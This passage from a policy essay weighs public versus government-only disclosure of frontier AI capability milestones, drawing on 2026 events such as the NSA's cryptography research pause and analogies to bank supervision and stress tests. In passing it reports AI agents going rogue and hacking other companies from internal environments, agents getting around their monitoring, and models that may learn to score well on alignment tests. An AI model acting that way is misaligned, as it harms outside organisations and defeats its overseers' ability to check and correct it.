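This argument therefore requires giving evidence, and preferably access to the model, to people who know what to look for. An announcement that a model has reached a milestone contains no evidence for them to check. Even a questionnaire is a poor substitute for access. A friend of Cotra's compared METR's exercise to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. A few hundred vetted researchers might catch most of the flaws that ten thousand would.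 The argument for also publishing the evidence is that nobody then has to guess in advance who will spot a flaw.

### Who would advise the officials?

If developers report only to the government, officials will need help judging the reports. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Its central feature is "total research transparency", under which outsiders could see nearly everything that a company's own researchers see, except the model weights and a little other sensitive data. This is the most open of four arrangements the group compared.

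Part of the group's reasoning also applies without a treaty. Officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which training methods to allow and whether a safety case is sound. If the information is confidential, the only technical experts who can discuss it are the developer's employees, so officials would rely on people with a conflict of interest for their most important decisions.

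Researchers can currently learn a good deal about a model by reading its "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before answering. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that might develop a model that reasons in a form people can't read, because it performs better. The company would have spent money on that advantage, so it would have a reason to persuade a government auditor that the method is safer than it sounds. Academics with no product to protect could dispute this, but only if they knew about the method.

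Sharing reports with rival companies would help, because rivals are quick to point out each other's recklessness. But the companies would all still dislike rules that bind the whole industry. Publishing the reports would let anyone analyze them, and officials could use work by people they had not chosen. Judges could use that work too, if a company challenged a regulator's decision.

People can accept this argument without thinking the developers are dishonest. On the podcast, Kokotajlo said that companies racing each other will convince themselves of whatever conclusion lets them continue. Ball disagreed and thought that the leading companies, including OpenAI, had mostly behaved responsibly, but he added that policy should not rest on his hunch about a company's culture.

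The weakest premise is that officials have nobody else to ask. A government could remove much of the problem by hiring its own specialists and giving them clearance to read the reports. Kokotajlo doubts that the White House would bring in many, since each one could leak. Wilbin, summarising an interview with Cotra, warns that agencies may also fail to interpret evidence fast enough to sound an alarm.

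Legislators are worse placed than the executive branch to learn about capability milestones. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, and that its chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. The senators heard instead from outsiders, including Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety lab Apollo Research. In his article about the appearance, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he cited Anthropic's published figure that its Claude models were leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

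An outsider could cite that number to legislators only because Anthropic had released it, but nobody at the hearing could have checked it independently. Kokotajlo, who also testified, told the senators that even specialists get little access. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that several swarms of AI agents had gone rogue, and that METR could investigate only one of the incidents, with six days on site.

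Officials therefore need evidence to reach experts who have no stake in the product and are free to talk about it. Confidential access for independent academics would partly meet this need. But if officials choose the academics, they can choose agreeable ones, which they can't do if the evidence is published.

### Is the science ready for private verdicts?

After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, several frontier developers promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to staff, data and unreleased models. Cotra worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature.

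An accountant can approve a company's books without publishing every receipt, because accountants agree on how to check them. Cotra argues that there is no such agreement on how to check the risk of people losing control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its overseers. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that the model has learned to do well on the tests. The companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. A private verdict of "low risk" therefore depends on judgements that reasonable scientists would make differently, and readers who can't see the evidence have to trust those judgements.

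She concludes that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their findings as possible. Scientists would still have to trust evaluators to report honestly what they saw, but could decide for themselves what it meant.

She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from each other. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to swap details privately, so company researchers already read rivals' published reports for ideas about training and monitoring. But those reports rarely contain enough detail to copy. Second, outside scientists could help write safety standards, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently because they have less to gain from speed. Third, readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one.

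An earlier case fits her argument. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes an independent analysis of OpenAI's tests of whether its o1-preview model could help someone make biological weapons. The analyst couldn't tell from the published multiple-choice tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. A confidential report containing only OpenAI's conclusion would have hidden this weakness in the tests.

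Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes instead that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on the results. Cotra thinks that today's claims are too imprecise for this, and wants open-ended investigation first. Apollo's method would be better if developers made more precise claims, but for now Cotra seems right about the claims. Both approaches would make the results public.

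Readers also have reason to want to check the evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the title *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

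The terms of researchers' access also matter. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. If METR publishes its evidence, readers can judge its reasoning without first deciding whether its staff are too friendly with Anthropic.

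But this has limits, because the evaluator still selects the evidence. METR published its methods when it investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but it did not share its prompts or code. Cotra, who worked on that investigation, attributes this to limited staff time and companies' trade secrets. Shared evidence also does not always lead to agreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated a more than 50% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about 20%.

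Anthropic accepts part of Cotra's case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence along with their conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence those reports contain.

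Cotra's argument is the most demanding of the four because it requires public evidence. The evidence must be public because rival companies learn from each other mainly through what they publish, and because an evaluator should not choose its own evaluators.

### Are people owed a warning and a say?

The last argument is about fairness. A sharp speed-up in AI research would affect people who played no part in it, and people affected by a decision have a claim to hear about it in time to prepare and to influence it. They can't do either if they learn of the speed-up a year later, so developers should tell them when it happens.

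A model can affect people outside the company that built it even if the company never releases it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from Anthropic also hacked into companies from internal environments that were meant to be secure. Bengio and Stix (2025) had already warned in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* that private development inside AI companies was a serious threat to society.

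For a warning, speed matters more than detail. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to the time they notice them, so that the public can prepare. Who can use a warning depends on the danger. If a model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately, but telling everyone at the same moment would mostly help people looking for such a model. No small group can prepare for faster AI research on everyone else's behalf, because legislatures, universities, employers and students would each have to adjust their own plans. The case for a public warning is therefore much stronger for faster AI research than for weapons.

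The public needs more than a warning to have a say in decisions about AI. Kokotajlo lists questions that a small group inside a company and the White House would otherwise settle alone, such as whether an AI should always be honest or may lie for the greater good, and whom it should obey if the government and the company's leaders disagree. Technical skill doesn't qualify anyone to answer these questions for other people. FAI's article notes that every frontier company has said that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, so a developer can't easily reject the principle.

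To take part, people would need to be told in ordinary language that the milestone has been reached, what the developer plans to do next and why it thinks the plan is safe. They would not need test logs. Publication would give them a limited say but no vote. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, but he thinks they would hear from a much more representative range of voices first.

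### Can the public judge, and is it only hype?

Most people can't evaluate a claim about AI research, which is a common objection to telling the public, and hardly anyone will read a 186-page risk report. But people usually rely on journalists, academics, campaigners and rival companies to evaluate technical claims, and these groups correct each other. If the report is confidential, people have to rely on one office. Kokotajlo expects public pressure to improve safety cases, because when someone raises a worry, the company's press office has to ask the technical staff for an answer, and they have to write down their reasoning.

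The objection is reasonable when a developer publishes figures without explaining them. Few readers would know what it means for a model to "lead" 26% of a company's research, and some would assume that it had replaced a quarter of the staff. A developer should publish its definitions alongside the figures. Otherwise it may cause alarm or false comfort, and a correction will reach fewer people than the original claim.

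Companies might also stop looking for problems in their models. The AI Futures Project admits that total transparency could discourage research into how models misbehave, because companies could no longer keep embarrassing results to themselves. Kokotajlo and Ball's plan has the same weakness, since the duty to announce begins only when the company observes something. Requiring companies to run the tests, as well as publish the results, would reduce this risk. Confidential reporting gives companies less reason to avoid testing, which may be the best argument for it apart from those about rivals and security.

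A developer can impress investors, customers and recruits by saying its AI is speeding up research, so people have good reason to discount what it chooses to announce. Confidential reporting doesn't solve this, because a company that wants a defence contract or favourable rules can exaggerate to officials too, and nobody outside will be able to contradict it. A duty to publish on a fixed schedule works better than voluntary announcements, because it forces a company to report even when it has made little progress.

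Kokotajlo told the senators how to check a related suspicion, that companies talk about slowing down only to look responsible. If they really slow down, he said, the trendlines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will bend downwards. Outsiders can check for exaggeration in the same way. If a company reports that its research speed has doubled, and then doubled again, its models should soon be noticeably better, and outsiders can point it out if they aren't. They can do this only if the company publishes the same measure, defined in the same way, every time.

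## Why tell only the government?

A developer that publishes everything it learns about its models will eventually publish something that helps an attacker. That risk is the first reason some people prefer government-only reporting, in which a developer tells a public authority in confidence and publishes nothing equivalent. They also worry that publication speeds up rivals, and that a company will test less if it has to announce what it finds. And they point out that the public can't order a developer to stop. These arguments are strong for weapons and hacking skills, but weaker for a jump in the speed of AI research.

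### Should defenders hear first?

Security researchers have long reported software flaws privately to the software's maker. The maker fixes the flaw, and the researchers publish it afterwards, often about 90 days later. This gives users a fix before criminals learn how to exploit the flaw.

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this custom to AI. By "dual-use capability" they mean a high level of skill that seriously threatens security or public health. Examples are making it much easier for a novice to build a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and deceiving people to escape their control. Their scheme has four steps:

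1. A finder, such as the developer or an independent researcher, gathers evidence that a model has the skill.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a clearing house that Congress would set up inside the government. Some finders would have a legal duty to report, and others would volunteer.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and forwards the noteworthy ones to "defenders", mainly the agencies responsible for the danger in question.
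4. The defenders study the skill and prepare for it, with as much time as possible before the public hears about it.

In one of two worked examples, a developer discovers before release that its model has a new hacking skill, and the government and the developer use that skill to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, someone improves a freely available biological design tool so that it gives real help with designing pathogens, and the government tracks the field and gradually develops countermeasures. A head start is worth more in the hacking case because outsiders don't have the model yet, whereas anyone can already download the biology tool.

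The clearing house would delay publicity but not forbid it. O'Brien and colleagues call their scheme a floor for information-sharing, which leaves other channels open. This version of the security argument concerns who hears first, and it supports a long silence only while defenders are still using the extra time.

The scheme also depends on a definition of dangerous capabilities that nobody has settled. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said, without prompting, that existing definitions were too vague. Companies might report everything because they fear liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little because they doubt their legal protection. The clearing house would also hold a catalogue of the most dangerous things AI can do, which foreign spies would want to steal.

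*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what twenty people from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking agreed at a two-day meeting. They recommended that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because AI has accelerated research. This should happen by the time AI agents could improve to catastrophic levels of ability within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with general technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

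Clymer and colleagues' reason is what they call adaptation lag. How well society is protected depends on the time between a developer telling the government about an ability and that ability reaching people who would misuse it. When they wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release, so abilities that appeared inside a company could surprise officials. They suggest continuous testing of internal models and interviews with technical staff.

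Adaptation lag is a good reason to tell governments quickly, but it doesn't require withholding the information from anyone else. The recommendation also covers risks, so a company that doubled its research speed might not report it if it hadn't concluded that this created a catastrophic risk. California's confidential summaries have the same gap. And because companies would report to their "home governments", the American government wouldn't learn from these reports what Chinese companies are doing, nor would the Chinese government learn about American ones.

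### The encryption findings of 2026

Cryptography provides the best recent test of the security argument. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A cryptographic weakness is a faster way to solve one of them.

In July 2026 Anthropic published two such advances. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, welcomed the new skill. The internet is moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, and Green thought there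 could be no better time to find out which of the new schemes are weak.

Other findings did affect cryptography in use, and the companies took those to the government. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had since the summer been reporting faster-than-expected progress to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, and to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the AI Safety Institute. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

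The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. But sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

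The public heard about the companies' discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national-security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

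On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on its website. They confirmed that:

- researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the federal post-quantum standards;
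- both companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when;
- both would finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

They did not name the affected algorithms or mention a pause, and they said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

The companies were right to withhold the methods. Nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics, and replacing the affected cryptography across the internet will take years. Until that is done, any intelligence service or criminal with enough computers could use a published attack.

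The case for delaying the warning itself is weaker, because the remedy was already public. A bank doesn't need to know which problem has become easier to solve before it starts replacing its encryption. It benefits from starting early, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have a method. Foreign researchers would also learn from an early warning that there is something to find, and that risk might justify waiting weeks while companies secure their work. But the companies won't publish their dates, so nobody outside can work out how long other organisations went unwarned while the companies and officials knew.

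Confidentiality also didn't prevent alarm. Faisal reports that rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply after the announcement. Bitcoin owners couldn't tell from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind their coins.

### Can a government keep a discovery to itself?

The NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a first look at any significant code-breaking result, according to Geo News. Sam Altman supported a strong government role and called code-breaking research a huge national security issue. A first look would help the government protect its systems, but it would also give a code-breaking agency time to use a weakness before anyone else could repair it.

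*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) separates two issues that the NSA's plans treat as one: how to disclose dangerous discoveries and whether to slow research. Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that people should disclose such discoveries carefully and give others time to respond. She opposes slowing the research because cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

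The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. Another source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

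This shows that a confidential report gives officials a reason and a chance to restrict the research as well, though it doesn't show that the companies should have told the public instead of the NSA. Supporters of government-only reporting may welcome giving officials that opportunity, but they need to defend it separately, because the case for telling defenders first doesn't imply it.

### Would publication speed up rivals?

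Kokotajlo, who now argues for openness, once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He expected the winner to be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power. In his April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, he explained why he had changed his mind:

- Rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone.
- The Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't.
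- Safety cases and internal test scores mostly contain things that foreign spies will already know or that don't help anyone build a model.
- A developer can keep model weights away from terrorists while still telling the public what the model can do.

He had also come to worry more about a small group gaining extreme power, even if its members started with good intentions.

The argument that rivals learn little from a public report is stronger for states than for companies. American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the United States, so a company might learn a great deal from a competitor's report that contains nothing new to the Chinese government. The report could show it which line of research works and help it raise money for a large investment. If outside researchers get access to the model, the company might also obtain the model's answers and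 train on them. Developers who give their models away would benefit too, and would pass the gains on to everyone.

Much of this danger comes from publishing methods, which the 2024 plan by Kokotajlo and Ball let companies keep secret. People in the industry and their investors also tend to know roughly what is going on, so secrecy mostly keeps information from people without the right contacts.

Speeding up a rival is harmful mainly if it makes companies less careful. A company with a comfortable lead can slow down for safety, while one with a rival close behind may feel that it can't. This justifies secrecy only if the leading company would use its lead to be more careful, and there is little evidence that it would. The source who complained to Reuters about the pause counted the lost time as damage, although the government had requested the pause for security reasons.

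Kokotajlo also cites the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He writes that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

The historical record mostly supports his account. Ordinary members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. In 1943 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, persuaded Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating military spending, to leave the project alone. But the War Department told a few leaders of the House and Senate about the bomb in 1944, so it is too strong to say that Congress knew nothing. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was passing the bomb's design to Moscow.

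Kokotajlo leaves out that secrecy worked against Germany, the enemy the project had set out to beat. German physicists interned by the British were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. Fuchs gave Moscow a design, which is far more useful than knowing that a project exists. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, instead of in 1949. The comparison therefore supports guarding methods closely, but gives much less support to hiding a milestone from legislators.

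### Would companies stop looking for bad news?

A duty to publish bad results gives a company a reason not to look for them, as the AI Futures Project conceded about its own plan. A company that publishes a bad result may lose customers and face lawsuits, and it can avoid both by choosing an easier test or stopping after the first reassuring result. If only an agency sees the result, the company has less to fear. METR's questionnaire offers some support for this, because four competing companies were willing to answer it when they could redact what they had shared.

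But an agency can hurt a company too. O'Brien and colleagues say several types of finder face disincentives to report to the government, and they list this among the main gaps in the American system. A company may expect tighter rules, or fear that the government will fold its work into a national programme. Companies also have an example from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings promptly and the NSA asked them to stop the research.

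One agency would struggle both to get frank reports from AI developers and to halt their work when needed, which is a problem for anyone who wants government-only reporting for both purposes. An agency that wants frank reports has to reassure the people who make them. That is why American pilots report their mistakes to NASA, an agency that can't discipline them. An agency that can halt a company's work can't offer the same reassurance.

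A legal duty to run the tests would help under either system, though staff could still do them badly.

The worry about honesty also applies less to research speed than to dangerous behaviour. A company needs to measure how much its AI helps its researchers in order to decide how many people to hire and how to use its computers. It also wants to impress investors, so it is more likely to exaggerate the speed-up than to avoid discovering it. It is more likely to stay silent about problems that come with the speed-up, such as research that nobody reviewed or AI agents that got around their monitoring.

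### Who can make a company stop?

If a developer wants to continue with a model that is too dangerous, only a government can force it to stop. Clymer and colleagues think governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly when safety clearly requires it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest less drastic steps, such as repairing weak points in infrastructure and managing relations with other countries.

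Governments can also ask competing companies to give up a promising line of research together, so that none loses ground by stopping alone. The NSA could ask three competitors to give up the same work in the same few months, which no journalist or academic could have done. A public campaign would have taken far longer. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has also rejected or pulled back several models, and that it has checked unreleased models more closely than the public knew. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it isn't clear why the administration keeps it quiet.

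His puzzlement is reasonable, because a government can usually act without keeping the public uninformed. Inspectors, for example, can close a restaurant and put a notice on the door. Officials might need to hide the details of a weapon or an attack, but they could still announce that they had blocked a model and give the general reason.

Telling the government also doesn't ensure that anyone will act. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that no agency clearly owned some of the newer risks, including AI systems that act on their own or deceive people. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis. But encryption is the NSA's speciality, and it has no comparable history with the pace of AI research. An office that receives a report outside its expertise may file it without acting on it.

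Even in cryptography the legal basis is uncertain. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA's proposals would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. The US government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption in the 1990s and failed. If officials need new powers, they have to ask Congress, and a government that has kept the evidence secret will find it harder to explain why it needs them.

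### Is a research speed-up like a security flaw?

Telling defenders first makes sense for software flaws because knowing about a flaw is often most of what an attacker needs, and a few people can repair it. Once they have, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret.

A doubling of research speed differs from a software vulnerability. A rival can't double its own pace by reading that Anthropic has doubled its pace, and no small group of defenders can deal with the change for everyone else. No fix would make publication safe, so a confidential report could stay confidential for as long as research keeps accelerating. By the time it was published, the warning would be useless to most of the people who needed it.

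The methods behind the speed-up do resemble a security flaw, or at least instructions for exploiting one. Clymer and colleagues warn that if AI systems can improve themselves with few resources, they could keep becoming more dangerous after being stolen. Developers should guard the weights and training methods of such systems at least as carefully as Anthropic and OpenAI are guarding their attacks on encryption. A regulator may need to see some of this material, but the public doesn't.

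Faster research will also turn up more flaws. A developer that works twice as fast will find the next weakness in encryption sooner, and will have to tell defenders about it first. But its competitors may be speeding up too, in which case they will reach the same discovery sooner and secrecy will give a shorter head start.

OpenAI has already announced a capability milestone without giving the public the capability itself. In September 2026 it said publicly that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Attackers learned that such a model existed, which gave them little they could use. A statement that AI had doubled the pace of a company's research would give them even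 less.

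## What happened in other industries where the regulator knew and the public did not?

American officials have used the main ways of handling this kind of information for decades. Bank examiners keep their findings secret. Chemical plants publish how much pollution they release, but Congress restricted access to data on their worst possible accidents. Pilots report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which publishes the reports without names.

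| Case | Content | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank, before March 2023 | Examiners' findings and ratings | The bank and its supervisors |
| Bank stress tests, 2009 | Projected losses and capital shortfall of each bank | Everyone |
| Toxics Release Inventory, since 1987 | Each plant's yearly chemical releases | Everyone |
| Worst-case accident data, since 1999 | How far a chemical release could reach | Officials, with limited access for researchers and the public |
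| NASA's aviation reports, since 1976 | Errors and near misses | NASA with names, everyone without |

Industries have different disclosure rules because they face different risks. Officials keep bank findings secret because frightened depositors can make a bank fail in a day, a risk that publishing a factory's emissions doesn't carry. If secrecy had worse results in one industry than publication had in another, differences between the industries might explain the gap just as well as the rules do.

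### Silicon Valley Bank: the examiners knew

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises many commercial banks. Its examiners study a bank's internal records, tell it in writing what problems to fix, and rate it on matters such as management and access to cash. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* notes that the confidentiality of these ratings overrides a listed company's duty to disclose material problems. If reports on AI milestones were confidential in the same way, a listed developer might be unable to tell even its shareholders about them.

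Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. The case of Silicon Valley Bank shows in unusual detail what supervisors did with the information they had.

The bank served mainly technology and life-science companies, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Insurance didn't cover most of its deposits, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put the money mainly into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about triple the number at similar banks. The warnings that mattered most came over the last 16 months:

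- **2 November 2021:** six findings on how the bank managed its cash, including the design of its stress tests.
- **31 May 2022:** three urgent findings, on the board, the internal auditors and the risk-management programme.
- **17 August 2022:** the first downgrade of the bank since at least 2017.
- **15 November 2022:** a finding on its interest-rate models, which examiners called "not reliable".

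On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

Until August 2022, examiners rated the bank satisfactory or strong in every category. They considered a downgrade in autumn 2021, but they and the officials they consulted decided they didn't yet have enough support for it, because another team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but it was still a draft when the bank failed.

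Few people outside the Federal Reserve could have noticed the delay. The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington grades the supervision that its regional banks carry out, and it graded San Francisco's programmes "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. The Federal Reserve disclosed these grades afterwards. Some of the staff who did the grading had also helped to decide the ratings of large banks.

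The fault wasn't new either. After the 2008 financial crisis, an internal review found that supervisors had spotted deficiencies without always demanding a quick remedy. According to the Federal Reserve, that review and a similar one in New York were never formally completed and circulated largely inside the institution. But in 2011 its inspector general publicly reported the same pattern in many of 35 bank failures. That general criticism evidently didn't fix the problem. Supervisors might have found it harder to wait if depositors and reporters had known about six findings at one named bank.

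### Would publishing the findings have saved the bank?

The CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) argues for publishing the ratings. It cites an estimate that one bank was effectively insolvent by September 2022, and objects that the public learned of the bank's condition only when it collapsed.

The losses weren't entirely secret, because banks had to disclose losses on their bonds in their accounts, if only in the notes, and an outsider could have added them up. The examiners' private knowledge was mostly about management, including their view that the board was ineffective and the risk controls were weak.

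The effect of publishing the six findings on cash would have depended on the date. In November 2021, before interest rates rose, publication might have driven away some customers and pushed the bank's managers to make repairs they could still afford. By late 2022, it would probably have started the run, as the bank's own announcement did within a day in March 2023.

Confidential supervision also has successes that the public doesn't hear about. In *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (2024), Gopalan and Granja used confidential ratings to study American banks. After interest rates began to rise, supervisors lowered one rating for about 16% of the banks most exposed to the increases, compared with 8% of the least exposed. Downgraded banks then held fewer long-term securities and more cash. The gains were modest, and some of these banks might have cut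 their risks anyway. Gopalan and Granja estimate that earlier downgrades would have reduced losses by $9.44 billion, about 1% of the main capital of the banks concerned.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure is limited evidence against secret supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the Board released material it normally keeps confidential because of the exceptional events, including the failure itself. Supervisors don't publish their files on banks they quietly rescue. A history built from released files will therefore contain far too many failures, and it can't show that secret supervision fails more often than open supervision would. The review was also written with hindsight, and it blamed the bank's managers and a loosening of the rules after 2018 as well as the supervisors.

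As with the bank, telling an AI regulator about a problem doesn't ensure that it acts. After an examiner called the bank satisfactory in July, it was awkward for colleagues to say otherwise in November, and the same would be true once an official had accepted a developer's safety case. The problem got worse as the bank expanded quickly between 2017 and 2020 while its scheduled supervision hours fell by over 40%. A developer whose research had doubled in pace could also move faster than its regulator's timetable allowed for.

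Regulators keep bank ratings secret mainly to prevent runs, and that reason doesn't apply to AI developers. Customers who hear that a developer's AI speeds up its research have no reason to leave, and the company wouldn't collapse if some of them did. The biggest worry about publishing AI progress is that competitors will copy it, since all of them would like a method that doubles research speed. A bank's poor condition gives its rivals nothing to copy, so the banking record isn't evidence of how rival AI developers would respond to publication.

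### The stress tests that regulators published

In 2009 the same regulators made their findings public. Investors had stopped trusting banks, partly because they couldn't tell which ones were solvent. Regulators made the 19 largest bank holding companies estimate their losses over two years, both under the expected economic conditions and under a worse recession. Regulators challenged these estimates and made their own. They published the method in April and each bank's result in May.

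GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that ten of the 19 banks needed more capital. Nine raised it from private investors, and the tenth, the car-finance company GMAC, got it from the Treasury. The Federal Reserve (2009) reports that the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November. Bank officials, credit-rating agencies and regulators told GAO that publishing the results had strengthened confidence, although some outsiders thought the imagined recession was too mild.

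Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, used share prices to check what investors learned from the bank stress test. They measured how far each bank's shares departed from what the wider market would predict around four announcements. Shares in the banks that turned out to need capital had already reacted differently from other banks' shares in February, more than two months before the results. Investors had therefore largely worked out which banks were weak, but not how much capital they needed. When the results came out, shares in banks with a bigger shortfall than investors seemed to expect did worse.

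Both findings have a plausible counterpart in AI, where insiders already know roughly which developer is ahead. The main thing they would learn from a published figure is the size of the lead.

The stress tests don't prove that publication alone calmed the markets. The government had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own, and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had told Congress in February that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. The cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt against default fell sharply around then, before anyone had seen a result. GAO also reported that some observers worried publishing such results without a promise of public money could cause runs. And Peristiani and his co-authors worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had an interest in the tests looking useful.

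AI regulators could copy the format of the bank stress tests. Every bank took the same test at the same time, under the same published assumptions. Ordinary bank examinations look at one bank at a time, and the evaluations that each AI developer designs for itself likewise cover only that developer. The remedy is harder to copy. Regulators told each bank that fell short the size of its gap in dollars and gave it about six months to fill it, but nobody can say how much money would make a weak safety case sound.

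### Did publishing pollution figures cut pollution?

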